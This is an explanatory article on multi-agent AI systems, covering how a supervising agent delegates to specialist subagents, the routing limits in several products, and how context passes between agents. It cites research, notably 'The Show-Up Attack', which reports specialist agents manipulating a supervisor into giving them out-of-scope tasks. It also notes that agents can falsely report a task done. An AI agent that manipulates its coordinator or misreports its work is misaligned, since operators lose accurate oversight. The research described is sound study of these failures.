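# Supervising Agents and Specialist Agents: Delegation, Ownership and What Humans Can See

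## What a supervising agent and its specialists are

A supervising agent is an AI system that takes a person's request, divides the work among other AI systems, called specialist agents, and combines their results into one answer. Large software companies now sell this arrangement as a standard feature. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, an undated developer guide, covers a beta version for GPT-5.6 models. Microsoft announced in *New and improved* (March 2026) that multi-agent systems were generally available in Copilot Studio, its tool for building business agents. Depending on the product, the supervising agent may be called an orchestrator, a lead, a root or a parent. The other agents are usually called "subagents", and many of them have no special skill.

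### Agents, tools, context and traces

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. Each time the model's output includes a request for an action, the program performs the action, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model's output indicates that the task is finished. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model.

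A tool is a function that a model can call and other software runs, such as a web search, a database query or a card payment. In OpenAI's interface, the model outputs a structured request with the function's name and arguments, and the developer's application runs the function and returns the output with the request's identifier. OpenAI runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. In both cases, conventional software handles the model's request before the action happens, and a company can log or block the action there.

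Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens that go into a model when it produces its next output. Tokens are the words and word fragments a model reads and writes. Only the context and what the model learned in training affect the output, so a complaint in a customer database has no effect until a tool call brings it into the context. The context window is the maximum length of the context. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, the window was 200,000 tokens and the system cut off anything beyond that, so the lead agent saved its plan to a separate memory before it started the other agents.

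A trace is the stored record of a run, with messages, tool calls and results in order. *What is a trace?* (hamel.dev, 2025) defines it as every step across all agents, from the user's first query to the final response. Vendors of monitoring software define the word differently, so one product's trace may hold less than another's. Even a complete trace can end in a false statement. Anthropic's guidance on evaluating agents distinguishes the trace from the outcome, using a flight-booking agent as an example. The agent may end by reporting that it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

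### The basic arrangement

Suppose a shop has charged a customer twice for one order. A customer service employee asks the supervising agent to refund the customer and write to her. The employee is the human supervisor, the person the system works for. One specialist agent reads customer records, another makes payments and a third sends messages.

The supervising agent begins with a task message (the instruction one agent writes to another when it assigns work) asking the records specialist for the customer's recent charges. That specialist works in its own context and may run a dozen queries, but it returns only a few lines, reporting two charges of the same amount, four minutes apart, and a single order. The supervising agent then instructs the payments specialist to refund one charge and receives a confirmation number. Next, it gives the gist to the messages specialist, which writes to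 the customer. Finally, the supervising agent tells the employee that the refund is on its way and that the customer has heard from the shop. The agents have exchanged at least six messages (three assignments and three results), of which the employee has seen none, having written one message to the supervising agent and read one reply.

Specialists can also delegate. The records specialist might start a helper to search an old archive, which creates a delegation tree made up of the supervising agent, the agents it assigns work to, the agents those assign work to, and so on. OpenAI names agents by their place in the tree, so "/root/reviewer/tester" is a tester working for a reviewer working for the root agent. Its interface sets no fixed limit on the tree's depth or the total number of subagents, though by default only three can be active at once. All subagents share the root agent's model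 and tools, so one is a "reviewer" only because of the text it receives. The specialists in the refund case differ more substantially, because only one of them can move money.

### Three forms of delegation

According to OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, the first design choice in a system with several agents is which agent gives the person the final answer. This choice distinguishes two of the forms that delegation takes.

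In one form, the supervising agent calls a specialist as it would call a tool. It sends text, gets a result back, and stays responsible for the reply. OpenAI recommends this for bounded jobs such as summarising or classifying, and the refund case above works this way throughout. Microsoft warns builders in Copilot Studio that a subagent without explicit instructions behaves like a standalone agent and replies to the user directly, so users get duplicate or partial messages. It advises builders to prohibit direct replies in the parent's instructions, in each subagent's instructions and again in the task message. Because the prohibition is a written instruction, its effect depends on how reliably the model follows such instructions.

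In a handoff, another agent takes over the conversation. OpenAI's sample code has a triage agent that can pass a user to a billing agent or a refund agent. The company released the Agents SDK, a code library, to replace its earlier research project Swarm. Willison's *OpenAI Agents SDK*, written at the release, describes a handoff as one agent passing execution to a different combination of tools and system prompt. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that open a model's context. If the customer herself had complained in the shop's chat window, a triage agent would have read the complaint and handed her over to the refund agent, which would have written the next reply. The triage agent would have had no results to collect and no answer to assemble, so it would no longer have been supervising that branch of the work.

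A connected agent belongs to another team or company. Microsoft says connected agents have their own orchestration, tools and knowledge, may have different privileges, and produce separate transcripts that someone must match up afterwards. In its example, an IT agent asks a sales agent about pricing. Inline or "child" agents, by contrast, are part of the main agent and share its context. Microsoft recommends them where one developer or a small team manages the whole system. In the refund case, the payments specialist would be a connected agent if the finance department had built it and ran it for the entire firm.

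Agents at different companies need a common protocol to connect. Google published one, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final in March 2026. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for builders, the calling side gets an agent card, which is a public file listing what the remote agent can do and how to reach it; a task with an identifier and a state, such as working, needing input, failed or finished; and the task's messages and products. The remote agent's tools, memory, model and internal plan stay hidden by design, and Google's specification lists "opaque execution" among the protocol's principles. If an outside payment company ran the payments specialist, the shop's trace could hold the request, the changes of state and the result, but not the steps in between.

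Ownership of a specialist and control of the conversation are separate, so these forms can be combined. For example, Microsoft advises builders to treat an entire connected agent as a tool with a description. The supervising agent then keeps control of the reply, while another team runs the specialist.

### Fixed workflows and agents that work as equals

A fixed workflow could also handle the refund without a supervising agent. A programmer writes the steps in advance: find the order, compare the charges, reverse the later one, send a standard letter. A language model might still word the letter, but it would make no routing decisions, which are choices about which agent gets a piece of work or whether to delegate it at all. OpenAI steers developers away from its multi-agent feature when they require "a fixed, deterministic execution graph". Anthropic argues against a fixed workflow for research,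 where each finding changes what is worth looking for next and nobody can write the steps in advance. Plain duplicate charges seem much better suited to a fixed workflow, and a shop that sees hundreds of them a month would probably do well with one. A supervising agent is worth having for requests that nobody foresaw, such as a duplicate charge on a card the customer has since cancelled.

Other systems have no hierarchy. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a design in which agents read from and write to a common store, and no agent coordinates the others. A records agent would post its finding that a charge is a duplicate, a payments agent would read the entry and issue a refund, and a messages agent would see the refund and write to the customer. If one agent stops, the others carry on. But two agents may do the same work, or respond to each other's entries endlessly.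 In a related design, the message bus, agents publish events and subscribe to topics, and a router delivers the events.

Anthropic's advice on when to prefer the hierarchy is not entirely consistent. The 2026 guide recommends it over a message bus when the sequence of steps is known in advance, whereas the 2025 account defends it because the steps are unpredictable. The two can be reconciled, since the 2025 account argues against hard-coded pipelines, while the 2026 guide compares the hierarchy with systems that react to events as they arrive. On that reading, a supervising agent suits moderately predictable work, where someone can say roughly what the parts are but not exactly what each will involve.

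### Where the arrangement comes from

The idea is much older than language models. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, addressed networks of separate processors, or nodes, that had to share out a problem without central control. A node with a task broadcasts an announcement, nodes able to do the task submit bids, and the first node awards a contract. In Smith's worked example, a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic, node 25 announces a task for nodes in a certain area that have a sensor. Node 42 bids with its position and a list of three sensors, and node 25 awards it the contract and specifies which two to use. The announcing node is the "manager" and the winning bidder is the "contractor", but these roles apply only within a single contract, so one node can hold both at once. A contractor may split its task and award the pieces to other nodes, becoming their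 manager, and the contracts then form a tree.

Bidding has mostly disappeared. Smith's contractors also ranked the managers (the sensor nodes preferred the nearest one), so each side chose the other. In Copilot Studio, the parent agent picks a specialist by reading its description, and the specialist plays no part in the choice. The closest design to Smith's in Anthropic's 2026 guide is the agent team, whose members claim tasks from a shared queue.

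*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, Microsoft, November 2024) describes an Orchestrator, a language model that directs four other agents: WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads files, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal runs them. ComputerTerminal is called an agent but contains no language model. To produce a slide presentation on recent papers, the Orchestrator might have WebSurfer download the papers, FileSurfer extract the findings, Coder write a program that makes the slides, and ComputerTerminal run it. The Orchestrator writes a plan first, but the agents don't have to follow it exactly. The paper compares the Orchestrator's exchanges with WebSurfer to technical support by telephone. The Orchestrator gives the instructions but cannot operate the page itself, so it depends on WebSurfer to carry them out and report what is on the screen. The supervising agent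 in the refund case likewise cannot operate the payment system itself and depends on another agent to do so and report back.

Magentic-One's Orchestrator called its specialists one at a time. In July 2025, *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* introduced M1-Parallel, a parallel system built on the same design. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Claude's research feature, in which a lead agent starts three to five subagents at once. Each subagent searches separately and returns its findings. The lead agent then decides whether it needs more, and another agent matches the claims in the finished text to their sources. At that time, the lead agent had to wait for the whole batch to finish and could not redirect a subagent midway, and the subagents could not coordinate with one another. OpenAI's current interface has actions for messaging an existing agent and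 for interrupting it.

### Why builders use it

The obvious reason to split a task among several agents is speed. When Anthropic's engineers asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, agents could look up each company independently, so several could work at the same time.

The other main reason is to keep clutter out of the supervising agent's context. OpenAI's *Subagents*, written for users of its coding agent Codex, explains that exploration notes, test logs and error reports can bury the requirements and decisions in the main conversation, and that a model's performance declines as such material builds up. A subagent keeps this material in its own context and returns a summary. The supervising agent then works from the summary alone and doesn't see anything the specialist left out.

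Using separate agents also makes a system more modular. Fourney and colleagues could add or remove an agent without rewriting the rest, and Microsoft recommends a separate agent where a subtask needs different access rules. Nearly all of these accounts come from companies that sell the models, and a system with several agents uses more tokens than one agent. OpenAI and Microsoft both tell customers to start with a single agent, and this advice carries some weight because it runs against their commercial interest. OpenAI adds that splitting too early creates more prompts, traces and approval points without necessarily improving the result.

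### What the employee does not choose

The employee in the refund case asked for two things. Carrying them out involves a good many choices that the employee never makes:

- whether to delegate the work, and to which specialist;
- which records the records specialist reads: the two charges only, or also the customer's address, order history and earlier complaints;
- whether the charges are a duplicate at all, since two equal charges could come from two orders;
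- what the payments specialist hears about the reason for the refund, and whether it checks that reason;
- whether the money goes back to the card or becomes store credit;
- whether the letter goes out before or after the payment has cleared;
- how much the letter admits, and whether it blames the payment company;
- which of these things the closing message to the employee mentions.

A human assistant would make most of these choices without asking, and most managers would want that. But one assistant would have made all the choices and could explain how they fit together. Here, the builder made some of them months ago in standing instructions, the supervising agent makes others as it writes its task messages, and each specialist makes the rest based on the part of the case it received.

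## How the supervising agent divides a task and chooses who does it

In the refund case, the supervising agent picked an agent for each step, wrote that agent's instructions, and looked up the charges before arranging any payment. Products differ considerably in how much of this they leave to the model. OpenAI's Multi-agent interface lets the root agent create specialists during a run, and the developer doesn't have to define any of them. In Salesforce's and ClickHouse's products, the builder lists the specialists beforehand and the model picks from the list.

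### Whether to delegate at all

The root agent doesn't have to delegate when OpenAI's feature is switched on. A developer can add an instruction that makes delegation more or less likely, and OpenAI offers two samples. One forbids subagents unless the user explicitly asks for them. The other tells the model to use them when parallel work would "materially improve speed or quality", so the model has to estimate the benefit before it has seen much of the work.

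Under OpenAI's criteria, delegation suits work that splits into independent, bounded pieces, such as searching separate parts of a large codebase or investigating several possible causes of a failure. A single agent is better when each step depends on the one before, when several agents would be changing the same file or record, or when one agent can finish the task in a short run.

Anthropic found that lead agents in early versions of Claude's research feature started 50 subagents for simple queries. Its engineers then set numbers in the lead agent's instructions: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for finding a fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten subagents only for complex research. For its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic later said that a task that involves exploring ten or more files, or that contains three or more independent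 pieces of work, is a strong signal to delegate, according to @IT's Japanese trade report *「Claude Codeでトークン浪費」の原因 Anthropicが明かす「サブエージェント」5つの使い所と止め所* (2026).

A person can also take the choice away from the model. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how well models delegate, includes a sample set of rules for the supervising agent. Under these rules, any instructions in the prompt about how to coordinate the subagents strictly override the model's own judgement.

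### Splitting the task

At first, Anthropic let its lead agent give subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The instructions did not specify which part of the topic each agent should cover. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

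A supervising agent can divide a task by the kind of work or by the knowledge the work requires. Anthropic's 2026 guide to coordination patterns recommends the second, which it calls context-centric decomposition. The refund case is divided by kind of work, into records, payments and messages. But the agent that writes to the customer needs most of what the records specialist found, such as whether she has complained before and when the second charge appeared. Under Anthropic's principle, one agent might well look up the charges and write the letter, and only the payment would go to another agent.

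Salesforce, the business software company, advises builders to divide work between agents where a human worker would pause and hand a task over. Its other two tests are whether the workflows use disconnected data and whether one process must keep running if another crashes. Salesforce's *What Is Multi-Agent Orchestration, and When To Build a Super Agent* adds that a specialist needs splitting further if a builder can't describe its purpose in one sentence without the word "and". These rules tend to reproduce the departments of the company that uses them, which makes the system easy to understand. But departments exist partly because one person can only learn so much, and it is not obvious that the same limit applies to a model.

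### Matching each part to an agent

In Salesforce's design, which is in beta, a "Super Agent" receives every request and compares it with the written descriptions of the specialists connected to it. It picks the best match and passes on the relevant context, such as the user's identity and a case number. The specialist does the work with its own reasoning and tools, and the Super Agent then takes back control and replies. For example, if an employee can't log in to her laptop, the Super Agent sends her request to the IT agent. If she then asks how many vacation days she has left, it sends that question to the HR agent, and she sees one continuous conversation.

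The supervising agent matches a task to a specialist using a few sentences of description. Salesforce argues that one agent shouldn't cover too many subjects, and gives the example of an employee who types "I have a question about my account", which could be about payroll, benefits or access to a computer system. A Super Agent reading the same words would also have trouble telling which she means, though it could ask her if its instructions provide for that.

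Claude Code also chooses specialists by their descriptions. According to @IT, Anthropic tells builders to describe when a specialist should be used, not its general abilities. The sample security reviewer, for example, is described as one to use before any commit (a saved change to the code) that touches authentication, payments or user data. "Expert in security" would also be accurate, but it would give the model much less information about when to delegate.

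The subagents in OpenAI's interface differ only in the text they receive, so the root agent doesn't have to match tasks to specialists. It can still delegate badly by writing the wrong task.

A correct final answer is weak evidence that the supervising agent routed the task correctly. In *The Show-Up Attack*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that a specialist can get a supervising agent to involve it in tasks outside its scope, and that these tasks often still succeed.

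### Starting agents, waiting and reassigning

Every agent in OpenAI's tree, including the subagents, has six actions for coordinating with the others. The right-hand column of the table shows how an agent might use each one to review a software change.

| Action | What it does | Possible use in a code review |
|---|---|---|
| `spawn_agent` | Creates a subagent and assigns its first task | Start a security reviewer |
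| `wait_agent` | Waits for an update in the calling agent's mailbox | Wait for the reviewers' findings |
| `send_message` | Queues a message for an existing agent without starting a new turn | Mention that one file is out of date |
| `followup_task` | Assigns more work to an existing subagent and starts or resumes its turn | Ask the security reviewer to check one more file |
| `interrupt_agent` | Stops another agent's current turn and keeps its context | Stop a reviewer that is reading the wrong files |
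| `list_agents` | Returns the tree, each agent's status and its last task message | See which reviewers are still running |

OpenAI's sample is a code review of this sort. The developer asks for three agents, one to look for incorrect behaviour, one for security problems and one for missing tests. The root agent starts all three, waits, reconciles duplicate or conflicting findings, and returns a prioritised list with file and line references. OpenAI's servers carry out the six coordinating actions, including starting subagents, so the developer's application has no step at which it can approve or refuse a new subagent in advance. It can still refuse a payment, whichever agent requests it.

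A root agent that waits for its subagents can get stuck over an ordinary web connection (HTTP). Over such a connection, OpenAI's response ends only when every active agent has finished or has paused for a result from the developer's application, which sends those results with its next request. If the root agent is waiting for a subagent that is waiting for the application, the response never ends and the application never sends the next request. One of OpenAI's code samples therefore instructs the root agent to start its subagents and finish its own turn without waiting for them. A persistent connection (WebSocket) avoids the problem because the application can send each result while the other agents are still working.

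Checking on progress also uses tokens. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an essay on Martin Fowler's software engineering site, recounts what happened when its author typed "check on the agents". The supervising agent's tool put a background agent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the main context. The same thing happened at a second status check. The supervising agent later ranked these checks as using more tokens than the duplicated work of four agents. The author, who had no token count for each call, treats that ranking as a hypothesis. OpenAI's `list_agents` returns only a status and the last task message for each agent.

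When there is more to do, the supervising agent can resume an existing specialist or start a new one. The sample rules in *MS-Eval* favor resuming an agent when it already has relevant context or the task continues its earlier work. A new agent is preferable for a review. Anthropic recommends using a new subagent to check code because it does not inherit the assumptions and blind spots of the main conversation. Similarly, the agent that decided the two charges were duplicates is a good choice for finding the order number, but a new agent would be better at checking that decision.

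### Limits on the tree

OpenAI's default limit of three active subagents applies to the whole tree, including subagents created by other subagents, and excludes only the root agent. In the code review, a helper for the security reviewer can't be active while all three reviewers are. Developers can raise the limit, and OpenAI sets no fixed maximum. The tree's depth and total size have no fixed limit either, so the default restricts only how many subagents are active at once. A run could still create a hundred subagents, three at a time, and the developer would pay for all of them.

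Salesforce recommends at most seven specialists for each Super Agent. It also has a rule against deeper hierarchies, so specialists respond but do not route work onward. If one specialist tries to call another, Salesforce advises the builder to rethink the design rather than patch the instructions.

ClickHouse, a database company whose agent builder has a beta version of subagents, sets four fixed limits on delegation. A parent can list at most 10 subagents, the tree can reach at most five steps below the root, and a single run can load at most 50 different subagents and 100 subagent configurations in all. The last two limits restrict the size of the tree most, since ten subagents per parent over five levels would allow more than 100,000 positions. None of these limits restricts how often a parent can call the same subagent.

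ClickHouse also requires the person running the parent agent to have access to each subagent on its list. The system silently skips any subagent that the person can't access or that someone has deleted, so ClickHouse advises builders to design parent agents that can cope with a missing subagent. If the shop in the refund case added a fraud checker as a fourth specialist, an employee with access to it would get a fraud check. A colleague without access could make the same request and get no check and no error message. Skipping may be a reasonable default for a subagent that tidies up formatting, but stopping the run would be much safer when a fraud checker is unavailable.

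### What a routing decision settles besides speed

Delegation often changes which model does the work. In October 2025, Willison quoted Catherine Wu, the product manager of Claude Code, as saying that the tool used Sonnet 4.5 by default but ran its subagent for exploring a codebase on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The tool's builder had chosen that model in advance. In July 2026, Willison (2026) left the choice to the agent, telling Claude Code to "use your judgement to decide an appropriate lower power model" for all coding tasks. The agent saved the instruction in a memory file for the project and from then on chose the model for each coding task.

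The saving can be large. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports Anthropic's figures for a team in which Fable 5, an expensive model, plans and the cheaper Sonnet 5 carries out the work. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the team reached 96% of Fable 5's solo performance at 46% of the cost. In the reverse arrangement, which Anthropic also described, Sonnet 5 does the work and consults Fable 5 about once per task. On a coding test, that pair reached about 92% of Fable 5's solo performance at 63% of the cost.

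Independent evidence is less favourable to pairing a strong planner with weaker workers. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) mixed stronger and weaker models on a related web-search benchmark. In all three model families tested, supervised teams did better with the strong models as specialists than with the strong model in charge. With Anthropic's models, a weak supervising agent over strong specialists scored 0.42, against 0.32 for an all-strong team. In a further exploratory test, mixed teams under a supervising agent scored 12.6 percentage points below all-strong teams on average. Those models are older than Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, and Anthropic was selling a cheaper arrangement, not the best possible one. Still, a company that gives the specialist work to the cheapest model should test that arrangement on its own tasks before relying on the 96% figure.

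Routing also determines which data is searched, because each specialist looks for the answer in the systems it can reach. Given the ambiguous question about "my account", the HR agent would search payroll records, while the IT agent would search login records. Anthropic's engineers noted that an agent searching the web for something that exists only in Slack, a workplace chat service, cannot succeed however well it searches. When all agents share the same tools, as in OpenAI's interface, the choice of agent does not limit the data in this way.

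Third, the supervising agent's choices can affect whether anyone checks the work. If a checking agent is one specialist among several, the supervising agent may not call it. In Claude Code, a builder can get around this with hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points. A hook can have every commit reviewed, for example. OpenAI's documentation gives a small example of a check inside a run, in which two subagents look up two business proposals and the root agent has instructions to look up one of the proposals itself and compare the answers.

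A verifying agent also needs specific criteria. Anthropic warns that an agent asked only "is this good?" will approve whatever it receives, which leaves the team wrongly believing it has quality control. In the refund case, an agent told to "confirm that the refund is appropriate" would probably approve almost anything, but it would catch a real mistake if told to "confirm that both charges carry the same order number, and that nobody has refunded either."

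### How small errors add up

A run like the refund contains perhaps ten choices of this kind. Suppose that each is right 95% of the time, and that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all ten are right is then

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

About four runs in ten would contain at least one wrong choice. With twenty choices, all would be right in only 36% of runs. For all ten to be right in 95% of runs, each choice would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

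The 95% is an assumption, and real choices are not independent. If the records specialist takes two separate orders for a duplicate charge, the refund, the letter and the closing message to the employee will all be wrong. When mistakes cluster like this, the same number of mistakes affects fewer runs. The share of runs without a mistake would be 95% if all ten mistakes always happened together and 50% if no two ever happened in the same run, so 60% is near the low end of the possible range.

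Checking each step also improves the figure. If the checks caught and corrected half of the mistakes, each choice would be right 97.5% of the time and about 78% of runs would have no uncorrected mistakes. Some wrong choices only waste a minute, whereas refunding a customer for something she did buy costs money.

### When delegation helps and when it harms

In June 2025, Anthropic published the best-known figure in favour of delegation. On its internal test of research tasks, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic also reported that agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and systems with several agents about fifteen times as many. By those figures, a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent.

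Much of the gain may come from using more tokens. In Anthropic's analysis of performance on BrowseComp, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance by itself. A team of agents has several context windows, so it can use far more tokens on one question than a single agent can. That is an advantage for a customer who is willing to pay for them, but it doesn't show that dividing the work gets better results for the same money.

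Kim and colleagues, at Google Research, Google DeepMind and MIT, set out to separate the two. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose answers a program simply joins together;
- a centralised team, in which a supervising agent directs the others and they report only to it;
- a decentralised team, whose members debate with one another as equals;
- a hybrid, with a supervising agent and some direct contact between the specialists.

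Every design got the same tools, task prompts and total reasoning budget, so a team's budget was divided among its agents. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations overall. The percentages in the table are relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Centralised team | Range across all four teams |
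|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% to +80.8% |
| Web search | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

Across all results, the teams did 0.3% worse on average than a single agent, but the results varied so much by task that this average is not very informative.

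The traces show why. In the financial tasks, one specialist could go through regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The supervising agent then combined their findings. A single agent working through the same sources in sequence could not cover them as broadly. The planning tasks involved making objects in the game Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into place and crafted the wall. The centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs didn't need separate agents, since looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages about them used up budget that the third agent could have used for crafting.

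The paper also proposes a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table fits this rule only loosely. A single agent had almost the same success rate on the financial and command-line tasks, well below 45% on both, but the centralised team gained 81% on the financial tasks and lost 19% on the command-line tasks.

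The statistics behind the rule are also weaker than the paper suggests. The rule depends on an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, which the researchers could no longer treat as confirmed once they accounted for having only six benchmarks. The single agent's score by itself remained significant, but that mostly means that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams. The rule did match 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. It seems sensible to use it as a reminder to try a single agent first, but whether the parts of a task are independent looks like a better guide.

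Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and a centralised team, which has a supervising agent, only 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the traces, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more wrong answers a team gives. The paper also compares how often a team and a single agent fail at the task, and those ratios are only about 1.1 to 1.3. Going by the average success rates, independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and a single agent 53.4%, a similar ratio of 1.18. The centralised team failed 53.7% of the time, practically the same as the single agent.

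Error amplification did not predict performance by itself either, once the regression controlled for the other measures of coordination. It predicted performance only in combination with the single agent's score. The comparison is also somewhat biased in favor of the supervising agent, because the program joined the independent agents' answers without comparing them or even taking a vote.

Supervision had some effect on quality. Teams with some form of cross-checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. But the centralised team completed no more tasks overall than a single agent, and it took an average of 27.7 turns compared with 7.2.

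Two features of the experiments limit how far the results apply to systems in use today. The most recent models in the main experiments were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and later models may delegate better or need to delegate less. The fixed budget also removes the advantage of teams that Anthropic thought most important, their ability to spend more. A bank that wants the best possible analysis of a merger and is willing to pay for it has good reason to use a team.

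The refund case is more like the Minecraft wall than the merger. The refund can't be paid until the charge is found, and the letter should come after the payment. On this evidence, splitting the refund task between agents is unlikely to make it quicker or more accurate.

### Folding specialists back into one agent

By autumn 2026, Anthropic was advising some customers to recombine work they had split among subagents. Its *Building agents* (2026), published on 22 October, discusses when to use fewer subagents and how to move their work into the main agent. According to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German trade report, the advice is aimed at systems structured like a company's organisation chart, with a supervising agent above separate agents for invoices, shipping and returns, each built by a different team.

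Anthropic's alternative is a single agent that loads instructions and searches for tools only when it needs them. Instructions for handling returns, for example, stay in a separate file (a "skill") until a return comes up. In Anthropic's customer projects, this often worked better than a team of subagents or one agent with an enormous prompt, and it was usually cheaper and faster. One customer found it roughly twice as fast as its earlier system. Anthropic doesn't name the customers, so outsiders cannot check these results.

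According to KIberblick, the problems Anthropic found were partly technical and partly organizational. Each handoff between agents is a summary, so it loses detail. Teams build overlapping subagents with no clear owner and add rules to a shared prompt until the rules contradict each other. Each team improves its own part, but nobody measures the overall result.

This is consistent with Anthropic's 2025 claims. The research feature divided one question among temporary agents that searched in parallel, whereas the organisation chart divides a business among permanent agents, most of which are irrelevant to any given request. An invoice agent, for example, does not help a customer get a faster answer about a late parcel.

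Salesforce and Anthropic give conflicting advice about an agent that covers so many subjects that its instructions run to hundreds of lines and it begins to skip some of them. Salesforce recommends splitting it up, while Anthropic recommends keeping one agent and showing it only the relevant instructions. Salesforce gives no measurements for its view, and Anthropic's measurements come from unnamed customers. Kim and colleagues did not test skills, but their results for tasks made up of dependent steps favour one agent.

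Loading instructions on demand doesn't solve every problem, though. One reason Salesforce gives for splitting work among agents is that an HR agent may be unable to reach payroll data in a separate part of the company's Salesforce system. Salesforce's Super Agent doesn't solve this either, because it and its specialists must all be in the same part. In the refund case, the shop may want a separate payments specialist so that the agent reading customers' complaints cannot move money.

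## What information agents pass to one another

A specialist's context begins almost empty. The messages specialist in the refund case starts without the employee's request, the two charges or the payment confirmation, and it can't write to the customer until it receives some of this information. Designers provide four ways to pass information between agents: a task message, a copy of the supervising agent's history, a result returned to the supervising agent, and files or memory that several agents can open.

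### Task messages

The simplest method is for the supervising agent to write a message for each task it delegates. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, includes a system that works this way. The supervising agent describes the task and the context in two free-text fields, and the coding specialist sees only those. Each call to the specialist starts a new conversation, although files in the workspace remain. The guidance on what to write is general: be clear and specific, and "include relevant context".

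The receiving agent gets the information that the supervising agent selected as relevant before the work began. It doesn't get the person's own words or any fact that seemed unimportant at the time. It also can't tell whether a missing fact was left out or never existed, so it has no particular reason to ask about it.

Some products give a subagent standing instructions along with the task message. According to mythos.one, a site of personal notes on Claude, an ordinary subagent in Claude Code starts with its own system prompt, the task message, the project's instruction files and any skills the builder has preloaded, but none of the parent's conversation. Skills active in the main session don't carry over. *The Orchestrator's Tax* describes how its author had assumed they would, then discovered that his subagents had been working without the coding and design guidance he had chosen for the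 job.

### Copies of the history

The supervising agent can give a specialist the conversation so far instead of writing down what the specialist needs. In OpenAI's interface, the root agent uses a setting named `fork_turns` to copy everything, nothing or the last few turns. OpenAI adds a line to the root agent's instructions saying that it can use this setting to decide how much context to pass to its subagents.

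Users on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, report from Codex's source code that by default it copies everything in the parent agent's context to the child agent, except such things as the parent's reasoning and records of tool calls. If so, the product's default often determines what the child receives, and nobody selects individual facts. The copied context shows what the person asked for and how the conversation went, but not which parts matter for the child's own job. The child learns of later events only if another agent sends it a message.

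A copied history also contains instructions meant for another agent. Trellis, a tool that supplies standing instructions to coding agents, had a rule that the main agent should wait for the subagents it had started. A subagent with a full copy of the history could see the record of its own creation, apply the rule to itself, and wait for itself to finish. In one case the timer was set to eight minutes. Trellis now instructs the main agent not to copy any of the history. According to the forum users, Codex leaves tool records out of the copy, but according to Trellis the subagent sees them, so the two accounts may describe different versions.

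Copying is popular partly because it is convenient and can be cheap. Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* explains that in Qwen's coding tool, every copy begins with the same text as the parent's context, so the provider can reuse its earlier processing of that text. Even with that saving, copying a long history to several hundred agents adds up to a lot of text. One user on the OpenAI forum compared two machines and found that 360 subagents with copies of a long conversation consumed 2.6 times as much of the usage allowance as 352 subagents in a new session, though this is a single comparison. Claude Code has also copied the full context by default in some sessions since August 2026, according to mythos.one.

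### Results sent back up

A specialist usually returns only its final answer to its supervising agent. *LCM* (2026), for example, describes a system for managing agents' context in which the subagent's intermediate tool calls stay private.

So the parent receives the conclusion but not the failed searches, the odd-looking records or the explanations the specialist rejected. Here the specialist chooses what to include, though the parent can influence that choice beforehand. OpenAI advises people using subagents in Codex to specify in the prompt what summary they want back.

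The specialist may itself be working from a shortened record. As the context of the root agent and of each subagent grows, OpenAI's servers automatically compact it, replacing older material with a shorter version. A final answer after a long job can therefore summarize material that had already been summarized.

### Shared files and memory

Agents can also share information through files or a common store. *Building an internal agent* describes a system in which a parent agent starts a subagent by giving the subagent's name, a prompt and a list of files, so the parent decides which files the subagent can open. Designs with a common store let every agent read everything in it.

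An agent that gets information from another agent's files learns only what is in the files it opens. It often doesn't know who wrote an entry, why, or whether it is still true. The agent that writes a file and the agent that decides whether to read it both determine what information is passed on. A file can also outlast the job it was written for, so a note about a customer's complaint in March may turn up in the context of an agent that is answering a different question in June.

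### The refund with too little context

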